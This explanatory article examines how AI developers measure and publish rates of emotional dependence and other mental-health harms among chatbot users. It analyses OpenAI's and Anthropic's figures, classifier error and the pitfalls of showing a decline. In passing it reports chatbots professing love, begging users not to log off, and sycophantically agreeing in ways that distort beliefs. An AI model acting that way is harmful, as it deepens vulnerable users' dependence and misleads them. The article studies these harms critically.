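# Publishing how often chatbots harm their users over time: emotional dependence and the problem of showing a decline

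## What is a harm rate for a chatbot, and why ask for one over time?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week. A small share of those people have problems that involve the chatbot. Some become emotionally dependent on it, which means they grow attached to it at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations (OpenAI calls this "emotional reliance"). Others show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), mania (a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgement) or suicidal intent, and the chatbot's replies can make matters better or worse. A harm rate is the share of a stated group, such as all users active in a given week, in which one of these problems appears.

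Individual cases cannot supply that number. The journalist Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals involving chatbots. People chose to send in these accounts, and nobody knows how many others with similar experiences did not. The total can also only rise, however safe chatbots become. Counting all the dependent people in the user base has a related weakness. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025 and at over 900 million by the following June. If one in a thousand were dependent at both dates, the number of dependent people would have grown by more than 100,000 with no change in the risk to any one user.

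### The exchange of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would become less restrictive. He wrote that OpenAI had limited it out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said that "we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025), so OpenAI could relax most of the restrictions and, around December, allow erotica for verified adults. He gave no figures to show that the issues had been mitigated. When critics objected to the erotica, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police" and that it would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis (Fortune, 2025).

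On 27 October, OpenAI published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated what share of users showed signs of each problem in a given week, and reported that ChatGPT's undesired answers in such conversations had become 65 to 80 percent rarer since August. A day later the New York Times ran an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI and led its product safety team in 2021. Adler doubted that the company had fixed the problems. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes his central demand, that people deserve more than a company's word: "In other words: Prove it." Adler called the new figures a "great first step", but objected that OpenAI had released them "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

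That objection holds for half of what OpenAI published. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers with those of an August version of the model, but gave no earlier figure for the share of users in trouble. Readers could learn that the answers had moved closer to OpenAI's rules, but not whether fewer people were dependent, deluded or suicidal than in the summer. Altman's statement about mitigating "the serious mental health issues" could refer to either the answers or the users, and OpenAI was about to loosen its restrictions based on it.

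Others asked for the same comparison. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of American consumer-protection agencies, wrote for Georgetown Law (2025) that occasional blog posts with single snapshots were not enough. They wanted the same quantities measured repeatedly so that the public could judge whether harms were declining. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to a regular schedule and had warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. Platformer welcomed the release in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and hoped for an update within six months or a year that would show whether prevalence had fallen. In June 2026, Eric Lin, a psychiatrist and researcher at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for more data from the big model companies.

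### Signs, answers and people left worse off

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. The first is the share of users who show signs of a harm in what they type. The second is the undesired-response rate, which is the share of conversations where a risk is present in which the model answers in a way its developer's rules reject. The third is the share of people whom the chatbot has left worse off than they would otherwise have been.

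An invented chatbot has 100,000 weekly users. In one week of August, 150 of them write things that suggest dependence, across 1,000 conversations. The model breaks its developer's rules in 300 of those conversations, for example by professing love or begging the user not to log off, so the undesired-response rate is 30%. Of the 150 people, 40 are worse off for using the chatbot, because they have stopped seeing friends and sleep too little. The developer then retrains the model, and in a week of October it breaks the rules in only 60 of 1,000 such conversations. The undesired-response rate has fallen by 80%, to 6%. But the same 150 people still spend their evenings with the chatbot, which now occasionally reminds them that other people matter, and the same 40 still lose sleep and friends. The share of users who show signs of dependence is still 0.15%, and the share left worse off is still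 0.04%.

Something like this could easily happen with a real chatbot. OpenAI published a sample exchange with the retrained model in which a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it wants to add to human company, not replace it, and then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer remarked that this question draws the user into further conversation by inviting a compliment. An answer can satisfy the developer's rules and still prolong the habit they are meant to discourage.

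Better answers may also help people without changing the share who show signs. This is quite plausible for suicidal intent, since people have suicidal thoughts for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that about one in eight American adults under 26 seriously considered suicide in 2024. A chatbot that attracts many such people and steers them towards help may be doing good even though a high share of its users show signs. In this case, a developer can fairly argue that the answers are the part it controls. The argument is weaker for emotional dependence, because users are attached to the chatbot itself. If retraining works, the share of users who show signs of attachment should fall.

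News reports have mixed up these quantities with one another and with test scores. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that, by OpenAI's admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure apparently comes from a test in which the model followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and cautioned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

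Most readers care about the share of people left worse off, which is also the hardest to measure. Futurism describes a study of conversations with Claude that found moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" becoming more common. The researchers measured potential, not "confirmed harm", so they could not tell how many of those conversations had hurt anyone.

### Prevalence, incidence, unit and window

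A harm such as emotional dependence can have several different rates, depending on what is counted. Prevalence is the share of a stated unit (users, conversations, messages) that shows the harm in a stated period. Incidence is the share of people, free of the harm at the start of a period, who develop it during that period. OpenAI's weekly figures are prevalences. Platformer converted one of them into 1.2 million people "developing a potentially unhealthy bond", which describes incidence. The 1.2 million would include people who had been attached to ChatGPT for a year. If they were all new cases each week, more than 60 million people would form such a bond every year.

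For a rare condition in a stable population, a simple relation connects the two:

prevalence at a given moment ≈ incidence × average duration

Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes dependent each month and stays dependent for two months on average. The prevalence at any moment is then about two in 1,000. A mitigation (a change to the model or product meant to reduce a harm) that helps people recover in one month instead of two will halve the prevalence, even though just as many people become dependent as before. A mitigation that prevents new cases without helping existing ones will lower prevalence slowly, as the existing cases end. A developer can't tell these two effects apart from prevalence alone and also needs the incidence, the rate of new cases. Measuring incidence requires following the same people over time, which is more intrusive than taking a fresh sample each month.

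The rate also depends on whether one counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages in a week, spread over ten conversations. Two users show signs of dependence, each in five messages across three conversations. The prevalence is then 0.2% of users, 0.06% of conversations and 0.02% of messages. In OpenAI's October figures, the share of users with signs of emotional reliance is also higher than the share of messages, by a factor of five.

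The choice of unit also affects how the rate changes over time. If all 1,000 users start using the chatbot for spreadsheets and send twice as many messages, while the two dependent users still show signs of dependence in ten messages, the message prevalence halves to 0.01% even though nobody has recovered. This could happen with ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. A rate per user avoids this dilution, but it counts someone who makes one stray remark the same as someone who loses sleep for a month.

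The length of the period, or window, matters for a similar reason. If two of the 1,000 users show signs in each of four weeks, the weekly prevalence is 0.2%. The four-week prevalence is also 0.2% if they are the same two people each week, but 0.8% if they are a different two. Changing the window also changes who is in the denominator. People who open the chatbot every day make up a larger share of a day's users than of a month's, and they may well be the ones most at risk. Anyone who has stopped using the chatbot drops out of the count of active users, whether they got better or went into hospital.

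### How a classifier produces the count

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a developer counts with a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as showing the harm or not. The classifier is now usually a language model with written instructions. It misses some conversations that show the harm and flags some that don't. The invented counts below compare its labels for 100,000 conversations with the truth, which in practice experts have to estimate by carefully labelling a sample.

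| | Shows the harm | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 99,780 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, here 120 of 99,900, or about 0.12%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Harmless conversations so outnumber true cases that a classifier can wrongly flag only about one in a thousand of them and still be wrong about most of what it flags. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease and explaining that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

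The classifier in the table flags 0.2% of conversations when the true prevalence is 0.1%. If the developer rewrites the instructions and halves the number of wrong flags, the flagged share drops to 0.14%. On a chart of flagged conversations, that would look like a decline of nearly a third, even though no user's behaviour had changed.

### When a claimed decline is credible

A claim that a harm has become rarer is credible if the decline is real, too large to be noise, and caused by the mitigation, and if someone other than the developer can check all this.

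A real fall is a fall in the harm itself, not a change in how it is counted. The definition, unit, time window and classifier's error rates have to stay the same between the two dates, or the developer has to correct for the difference. Given OpenAI's warning about comparability, a lower figure next year would not by itself show that anything had improved. Noise is chance variation in a sample. A random sample with 100 true cases one month may well have 90 the next, even if the rate among all users has not changed. The rarer the harm, the larger the sample a developer needs to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

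A harm rate can really fall, and by a lot, without the developer having done anything to cause it. Suppose 150 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are dependent on it, and then 50,000 new people join who want help with office work and never become attached. Prevalence falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, but the same 150 people are still dependent. OpenAI says ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global and more diverse, so ChatGPT's harm rate could also change because of who uses it.

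People ask for an outside check because the developer has a stake in the result. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier essay in which Adler argued that AI companies will be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu adds that the subtitle of OpenAI's October post announced the 65 to 80 percent reduction in bad answers. A company can mislead without falsifying anything, by measuring a dozen things and publishing only the ones that improved. Outsiders therefore need to be able to repeat the measurement, or rely on an independent party who has repeated it. They also need to know in advance which figures the developer will release, so that it can't drop a bad one unnoticed.

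## What have developers published so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated how often signs of emotional dependence appear in conversations with their chatbots. OpenAI's estimate covers one week of ChatGPT use. Anthropic has published a one-week estimate for Claude and a trend over about a year, but the trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate.

### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

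On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published figures on psychosis and mania, on suicide and self-harm, and on emotional reliance. For each problem it estimated how many users and messages showed signs of it. It also compared the answers of older models with those of an updated GPT-5, which it had put into ChatGPT on 3 October.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
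| Users who show signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers on hard conversations that clinicians graded, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers within OpenAI's rules on an automated test, August GPT-5 and then October GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

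All the published declines are in undesired answers, not in the share of users or messages with signs of a problem. For real traffic, OpenAI published only how far the rate of undesired answers had fallen, not the rate itself. An 80% fall could mean that the rate among ChatGPT's answers to attached users dropped from 5% to 1%, or from 50% to 10%, in which case an attached user would still get an undesired answer most evenings.

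OpenAI's two suicide figures measure different things, so the ratio between them means little. The share of users covers people whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For emotional reliance, the 0.15% counts users who "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which is looser than the definition in OpenAI's own guide. Someone can be unusually attached to a chatbot and still see friends and keep up with work. OpenAI did not say whether the users it counted met the stricter definition. Some users also show signs of more than one problem, so adding the three user figures to get 0.37% would count them more than once.

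OpenAI called its analysis "initial" and warned that the estimates "may change materially" because it might refine its definitions, its methods might mature, or its users might behave differently. Only a change in users' behavior would reflect a change in the harm. If OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment fell to 0.10%, readers would need to know how much of the drop came from each cause. OpenAI still expects later figures to help it "to track our direction and progress", even if they are not comparable with these. That is hard to accept for prevalence unless OpenAI also applies the new method to old conversations or runs both methods side by side for a while.

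### Three ways of grading the answers

The three sets of results on ChatGPT's answers differ in which conversations OpenAI used, who graded the answers and which older model OpenAI used for comparison. The 80% and 42% falls for emotional reliance are therefore estimates of different quantities.

The falls of 65% to 80% come from production traffic, meaning people's real conversations with ChatGPT. This evidence is closest to users' experience, but OpenAI explained it least. It did not publish how many conversations it looked at or how it decided which answers were undesired.

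For the second comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations: 677 on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 630 on suicide and self-harm, and 507 on emotional reliance. This comparison was between the new model and GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5. Leaving aside the automated test on suicide, these improvements were the smallest of the three sets. The new model gave 58 undesired answers to emotionally reliant users for every 100 that GPT-4o gave. The clinicians' results are probably the strongest evidence that the answers improved, since trained people made the judgements. However, the clinicians often disagreed about which answers were desirable, and the network they came from also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI.

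For the third comparison, OpenAI had a language model grade the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests; a system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, which means undesired answers fell from about 49% to about 2%. The score for psychosis, mania and delusions rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

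These jumps partly reflect OpenAI's decision to build the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose that two models are equally good and that each mishandles 10% of conversations at random. If a developer builds a test from the conversations that the older model mishandled, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores about 90% without being any better. OpenAI's tests probably exaggerate the improvement too, though not necessarily by that much. The gains were smaller on OpenAI's longer-standing tests. For example, the score on conversations about the intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933, which cut the undesired answers by about half.

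A fixed test has one advantage, which is that every model is tested on the same conversations, so changes in who uses ChatGPT can't affect the score. The tests for emotional reliance and mental health did not exist when OpenAI released the August model, so OpenAI ran them on that model afterwards to get a starting value. It could in principle also get a starting value for prevalence by applying a new classifier to older conversations, if it still had them.

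### Georgetown's criticism

A week after OpenAI's post, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine criticised it in a piece for Georgetown Law. They objected to the missing schedule and said OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations. They also called its measures "self-selected" and asked to see the guides that define each problem and the answers OpenAI wants from its models.

OpenAI acknowledged that its count includes false positives but did not estimate how many, so readers cannot tell whether 0.15% is roughly right or several times too high.

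Georgetown's complaint about the choice of categories is less convincing. The three former officials wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it picked these and left out others, such as substance abuse. OpenAI had said briefly that it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. It added that its work on suicide already covered depression at its most acute. However, it didn't mention addiction to drugs or alcohol, and readers have no evidence beyond its own statement that clinicians approved the selection.

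Georgetown also asked how independent those clinicians were, whether they could overrule commercial goals, and whether OpenAI would publish any audits they had done. A clinician who can only grade finished answers has much less influence than one who can delay a release. OpenAI's post said the clinicians' work was writing, rating and advising, and did not mention any power to stop a launch.

### Anthropic's week of conversations

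In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which gives far more detail about its method. The study analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It aimed to estimate how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. The study calls this "disempowerment potential". An earlier Anthropic study (2025) examined how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship.

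The new study treats emotional dependence as part of what the researchers call amplifying factors, not as one of its three kinds of disempowerment. Amplifying factors are conditions that may make disempowerment more likely. Two of the four, attachment and "reliance and dependency", together come close to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance. The other two are treating the chatbot as an authority and being in a vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis.

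Nobody at Anthropic read the 1.5 million conversations. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these on every scale as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic published the resulting rates in its own summary of the study:

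| Level | Attachment | Rate | Reliance and dependency | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but the user's self-worth stays independent | about 1 in 150 | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | about 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Strong attachment that takes the place of relationships | about 1 in 450 to 500 | Difficulty functioning without the AI, distress when it is unavailable | about 1 in 450 to 500 |
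| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | about 1 in 1,200 | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | about 1 in 2,500 |

According to the summaries that Anthropic's software wrote of the severe cases, some users treated Claude as a husband or wife, with anniversary dates and a shared history, and kept "memory files" so that the same partner would return in the next conversation. One severely reliant user asked "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

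The reported prevalence of attachment depends heavily on how severe it must be to count. Severe attachment appears in about 0.08% of Anthropic's conversations, moderate or severe attachment in about 0.3%, and attachment of any degree in about 1%. OpenAI's 0.15% falls inside that range, but it is a percentage of weekly users, and a very attached user may have dozens of conversations in a week. The figures therefore don't show which chatbot has more dependent users. Sharma and colleagues also note that different chatbots attract different people. They published the full instructions they gave to the grading model so that other developers could run them on their own conversations and companies could be compared.

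The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of the sampled conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them. In 0.018%, users seemed to have taken actions they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. These are the closest published figures to the share of people whom a chatbot has left worse off. They are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never come back to say so. They also don't cover people who lose sleep or drift away from friends because of attachment to a chatbot.

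### How well the grader performed

To test Claude Opus 4.5 as a grader, Sharma and colleagues had a person label 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels to compare. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Its agreement was better than average on attachment and reliance. Coming within one level is a lenient standard, because a moderate case graded as severe counts as a success, and moderate attachment is more than twice as common as severe attachment.

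A test on 50 conversations also can't measure how often the grader wrongly flags a conversation in ordinary use. The researchers chose the 50 from English-language conversations that users had rated, and deliberately included many severe ones. If the whole process wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe attachment, those mistakes alone would produce more than half of the reported rate of 1 in 1,200. A test on 50 conversations would almost certainly not detect an error rate that low.

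The small model that screens conversations first causes errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the stronger model would have graded as moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it did the same in ordinary traffic, the published rates leave out a similar share of such cases. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates. Still, publishing these error figures lets outsiders argue about how wrong the rates might be, which they can't do with OpenAI's rates.

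### A year of rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not go back and grade ordinary conversations from 2024. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users gave them a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these, month by month, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and graded them all with the same instructions.

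The shares with moderate or severe disempowerment potential and with moderate or severe amplifying factors both rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of harm that had already happened also became more common that summer, then less common towards the end of the period. The same grader assessed every month using the same instructions, so a change of definition cannot explain the trend.

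One possible explanation is that people had started to talk to Claude about riskier subjects. The researchers checked this by looking at the six subject areas with the most disempowerment potential. All six had grown as a share of rated conversations, but the rates also rose within these areas, so the change of subject could not account for the whole increase.

Another possible explanation is that new models caused the rise, which roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A worse model alone would be expected to cause a jump at release, but the rise built up over several months. A new model can also change who uses Claude and how they use it, which would have a slower effect.

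Vulnerability in particular had become much more common in the sample. Sharma and colleagues offer three explanations. Users might really have been more vulnerable, which they consider unlikely. Users might have grown more comfortable talking about their troubles, or the group of people who rate conversations might have changed, even if Claude's users as a whole had not.

The last of these is a serious possibility, because it could raise the rate even if the number of conversations with disempowerment potential stayed the same. Suppose that users rate 10,000 conversations in a month. In 4,000 they are complaining about basic failures, such as broken code, and another 300, or 3% of the total, show disempowerment potential. A better model then halves the basic failures, so users rate only 8,000 conversations. The same 300 show disempowerment potential, but the rate has risen to 3.75%. The check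 within high-risk subjects doesn't rule this out, since people also complain about basic failures in conversations about health or relationships.

Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If people are especially inclined to rate such conversations, a small change in rating habits could shift the trend a lot. Anthropic concluded that it could not tell which explanation was right, though it stressed that the trend went in the same direction across subjects.

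The study gives reason not to judge progress by a model's answers alone. Anthropic reports that sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was also the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. Yet disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations. Both findings can be true because users bring their own habits to the conversation and often ask the chatbot to decide for them. Anthropic wrote that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

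### Releases since then

OpenAI does not appear to have repeated its prevalence estimates of October 2025. Four months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. The update contained no new figures on how many users showed signs of dependence, psychosis or suicidal intent.

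OpenAI has repeated its tests of the answers. With GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5, it added emotional reliance and mental health to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real traffic and from people trying to make it fail. These tests help compare one model with the next, but they don't measure how attached people have become. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced new default voice models that, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), make conversations feel more natural. A more natural voice might well make some people more attached to ChatGPT, even if every answer it gives is within the rules.

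In October 2026 OpenAI released figures on younger users in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. About two months earlier it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure time, and the average could be low even if a small group used ChatGPT very heavily. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day with it, they would add less than four minutes to the average.

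According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI also argued that its break reminders were working because teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder. The report does not include how many teenagers stop within five minutes without a reminder, and the argument needs that comparison because many conversations end within any given five minutes anyway.

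On the same day, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, published its own tests. It had used more than a dozen accounts to talk to ChatGPT as a teenager about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to 凤凰网, the system that should warn parents often did so late or not at all, and ChatGPT did not consistently suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI replied that warnings can take some hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none had produced a prompt warning. Tests on this scale can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for real families. OpenAI could use its own records to settle that question, by publishing how often its system detects a teenager in danger and how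 long the warning takes to reach a parent.

OpenAI evidently studies its users' conversations in more detail than it publishes. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal document leaked to it by an employee. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), people seek life advice in roughly one in seven ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people. In the document, OpenAI's own researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. OpenAI can also publish a regular series when it wants to, as it already does on how often people use ChatGPT and what they use it for.

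### The main measurements side by side

| Developer and measure | Unit | Period | Definition | Error figures | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prevalence | Weekly users; messages | One week, dates not given | "Potentially heightened" emotional attachment | None | Not in the February 2026 update |
| OpenAI, answers in real traffic | Answers to users with signs of emotional reliance | August and October 2025 models | Answer does not fully follow OpenAI's rules | None | One comparison between two models |
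| OpenAI, automated test | Answers to more than 1,000 hard conversations | August and October 2025 models | Answer follows OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance | None for the grading model | Yes, a standard test before later releases |
| Anthropic, prevalence | Conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | Attachment; reliance and dependency; four levels each | 74% exact agreement with a person, 96% within one level; screening loses about 12% of moderate or severe cases | One week only |
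| Anthropic, trend | Conversations that users rated | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential or amplifying factors | Same grader and same tests as above | Monthly, within one study |

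## Can a transcript show that someone is emotionally dependent?

OpenAI and Anthropic both estimated emotional dependence from what people typed to a chatbot. But much of what psychologists mean by dependence happens outside the chat, so some dependent people will show few signs of it in their transcripts, and many people who do show signs will not be dependent.

### The signs of dependence

Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, as the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out. Researchers mostly adapt ideas from other behavioural addictions, in which the activity dominates a person's thoughts, they need more and more of it, and they suffer when they stop. *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* proposes research into whether the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder also apply to chatbot use. If they do, a clinician would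 look for someone who has lost control over their use, puts it ahead of other daily activities and carries on despite bad experiences. The person's ability to function would also have to suffer, perhaps to the point of losing a job, so that clinicians don't treat ordinary habits as illness.

Emotional dependence also involves a bond. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They treated compulsive use with harmful consequences as a separate problem. Together, these definitions suggest three main signs: distress at losing access, displaced relationships and failed attempts to cut down.

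All three can easily be missing from a transcript. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can't tell it how they feel until they get it back. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may not mention them. Someone who deletes the app but gives in after nine days leaves the same gap in the log as someone who goes on a nine-day holiday. Anthropic's scale has the same problem. Its moderate level of attachment requires that the chatbot has replaced relationships, which a grader can only know if the user mentions it.

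In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 14 signs of emotional overreliance and looked for them in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adults who used Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services. At least one sign appeared in 72 of the histories (63%). The table gives six of the signs.

| Sign | Chat histories with it (of 114) | Instances |
|---|---|---|
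| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Shares private life | 35 | 608 |
| Depends on the chatbot for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Expresses distress about the attachment | 2 | 27 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The common signs are weak evidence of dependence. For example, one user counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion after asking for stories about its life as a spy. The signs closest to the clinical criteria almost never appeared. Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models as detectors. The models did well enough on 12 of the 14 signs but missed all six instances of compulsive return and of seeing no need for other people. Six instances are too few to prove that no model could find them. Still, a developer using transcripts alone would find very few instances of compulsive use.

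### A pattern across weeks

Suppose two users each write ten affectionate messages to a chatbot in a month. One writes them all on the night a relationship ends, then goes back to asking about recipes. The other writes one every third evening, while cancelling plans with friends. A classifier that assesses each message separately flags ten messages from each user.

Most published classifiers are given only a few messages at a time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gave its classifier one message and the three before it. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested were given up to five turns on either side of the one being classified. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, but the company did not say how many messages, or on how many days, a user must show signs to be counted.

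Labelling whole conversations can make long ones more likely to be flagged by mistake. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of classifiers that flag a conversation if any message in it shows the sign, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases long conversations towards false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, a harmless conversation of 10 messages has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 200 messages has an 18% chance. People who have long conversations would therefore look more dependent even if they weren't.

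The same researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, showed that a developer can also study whole accounts. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for roughly three months. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated what share of each day's conversations triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to those daily shares. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. For most signs, the typical user almost never triggered the classifier, while a few users triggered it in more than half of their conversations. This measure would distinguish a person who had one bad night from a person who writes every third evening. It would not explain why a line rose, because Phang and colleagues knew too little about what else was happening in users' lives.

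Outsiders who rely on donated logs can rarely follow a user over time. Among the 63 people in Nguyen and colleagues' sample whose logs had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

### What else looks like dependence

Heavy use is a poor measure of emotional dependence. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but among people with the same intensity of use, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. The survey can't show what caused either pattern, but a developer who measured only hours of use would put contented users and lonely ones in the same group.

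Practical reliance can also cause distress. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), one statement linked to dependence among young adults was about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without access to chatbots. Very few of these young adults used chatbots for companionship. A student who panics when a chatbot goes down the night before a deadline is dependent on it in some sense, but not emotionally attached to it.

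Healthy support is harder to distinguish from dependence. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' sample thanked a chatbot called Lexa for making her feel better after a conversation about her family, which the researchers give as an example of dependency. But Lexa had also encouraged her to seek support from people, and nobody would worry if she had sent the same thanks to a friend or a helpline. The researchers may be right about her, since she later told Lexa that she would always love it, but the thanks alone would not establish that she was dependent.

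Role-play causes the largest miscounts on companion services. A user role-playing a vampire romance may well type "I can't live without you," and a classifier that treats this as literal will count that user as emotionally dependent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated histories from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play that had nothing to do with the user's real identity. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 because they consisted only of role-played stories.

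But excluding all role-play would miss real cases of dependence, so any rule about fiction will misclassify some people. Moore and colleagues describe someone who used a chatbot to write a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters.

### How far raters agree

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's answers were desirable. They were not judging whether users were dependent, and OpenAI has not published an agreement rate for the judgement behind its 0.15% figure.

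Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each reject half of the answers, they will agree on 50% by chance, so 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If each rejects only one answer in five, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.19. OpenAI did not publish how often its clinicians rejected answers, so readers can't tell which kappa is closer to the actual one.

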